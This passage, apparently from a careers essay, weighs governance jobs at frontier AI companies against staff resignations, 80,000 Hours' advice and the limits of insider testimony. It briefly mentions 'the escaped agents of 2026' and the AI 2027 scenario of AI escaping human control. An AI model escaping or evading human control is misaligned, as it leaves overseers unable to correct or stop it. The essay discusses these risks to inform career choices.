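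Public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's post. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, say that the companies' chief executives added to the attention by calling for a slowdown, so the post was not the only cause. Forlini (2026) complained that he hadn't explained what anyone should do. Coxon's case is a poor guide for governance staff. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the company loses someone who was making its models more powerful, whereas a governance employee who leaves may have been restraining the company. An unknown policy associate who resigned would also probably get no attention.

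David Robinson, whose job was much closer to governance, led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

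The two statements are compatible, since a company can improve its safeguards every month while the danger from its models grows faster. Robinson's testimony matters to non-technical applicants because he had a job many of them would want. He could describe the risks of each launch, but he thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

### Brundage and Kokotajlo

Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2017 careers guide for 80,000 Hours, has a doctorate in the social study of science and technology. He spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he eventually led a team that worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for much more powerful AI (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, he was worried at first but came to accept it, partly because so many colleagues had raised the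 same concerns.

He resigned in October 2024 because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He also thought that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most valuable work better than people. OpenAI disbanded his team at the same time, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Five months later, he publicly accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. According to Fortune (2025), he objected that OpenAI now seemed inclined to release models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. A current employee could hardly have published that criticism. He later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI companies.

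Daniel Kokotajlo was a philosophy graduate student before he joined OpenAI's governance team. He left in spring 2024 because he thought the company was fairly close to building AGI and wasn't ready for the consequences. He told Fortune (2024) that people who tried to publish research on the risks faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Someone who takes a policy job to protect such research could find that their own colleagues restrict it.

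Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. His refusal helped expose the practice, which OpenAI then abandoned. He later led the work on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported in July 2026 that the team behind *AI 2027* had presented another scenario, *AI 2040*.

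Both men did things outside OpenAI that they probably couldn't have done as employees. They also relied on knowledge and reputations they had gained at the company, so their careers are some evidence for joining a company for a few years and then leaving. But other former employees may have left with less to say, or with a reason to keep quiet, and nobody has documented their careers.

### 80,000 Hours' advice

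80,000 Hours' overall recommendation is "it's complicated". Its current guide dates largely from August 2024, before SB 53 and the escaped agents of 2026. The charity rewrote it because events at the companies had made it more concerned about these jobs, as 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained. It consulted experts in three surveys, and gives different advice for different kinds of work:

| Kind of job | Advice |
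|---|---|
| Governance research and some advocacy | Consider it, but beware of helping the company write its own rules |
| Safety frameworks and release procedures | Consider it |
| Information security | Consider it, probably even at a less responsible company |
| Operations for a safety team | Often useful |
| Communications, marketing, sales, fundraising, personnel and general operations | Avoid it unless you have great trust in the company's leaders |
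| Research to make models more powerful | Avoid it on the same terms |

Most jobs open to people without technical training are in the fifth row. The charity has also heard of companies suggesting other jobs to people who had applied for safety work, so applicants may want to check during the interviews that the job is still the one they applied for.

80,000 Hours argues that people can't excuse taking a harmful job by saying somebody else would do it anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up would. The charity also wants employees to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to leave.

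### How far to trust the testimony

Current employees have a financial reason to defend their employers, since many own shares. Companies also tend to hire and keep people who believe in their plans. Some critics dismiss even employees' warnings as marketing, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Newton, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, thinks it is fair to accuse companies of this. But the accusation doesn't explain Hubinger's statement well, because saying "we have no plan" does little to promote a company.

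People who have left may want to justify leaving, and some have new employers to promote. Bengio was recruiting for his own nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just promised more than $200 million. Coxon is harder to accuse of self-interest. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's success.

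80,000 Hours has conflicts of interest of its own. It discloses in its guide that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the whole effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies. These ties would be more worrying if 80,000 Hours recommended most jobs at those companies.

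People who stay at AI companies and people who leave agree on a lot. Benton, who left Anthropic for the outside tester METR, and Hubinger, Benton's former manager, both think AI could kill everyone. Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, and they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. Those who stay and those who leave disagree about what would happen without them, which insiders can't observe any better than outsiders.

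Outsiders can check some of the companies' conduct. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, Brundage's team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of ethics left after less than a year. Outsiders can also compare successive versions of a safety framework or read a company's letters about bills. But a release that staff quietly delayed leaves no public trace, so insiders probably achieve more than the public record shows.

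### What to ask before accepting

An applicant can learn more by asking the employer than from any of this testimony. The most useful question is whether the team has ever delayed or changed a release, and who made the final decision. A manager who can describe a recent case, even with the details removed, gives the applicant a good reason to join. If the team only writes the report after executives have set the release date, the applicant should expect Robinson's frustrations.

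The company's record on legislation matters almost as much. Someone who supports mandatory audits should ask which bills they would be expected to oppose, and whether staff can decline to lobby against a law they favour. Applicants should also read the exit terms before signing and work out how many months they could live without the salary.

The answer could also depend on the applicant's other offers. 80,000 Hours points out that government institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute can't match the companies' pay, which makes recruitment harder. The runner-up for a government post may therefore be much weaker than the runner-up at Anthropic. An applicant with both offers would probably do more good in government, unless the company job carries real power over releases and would otherwise go to someone who doesn't care about their consequences.
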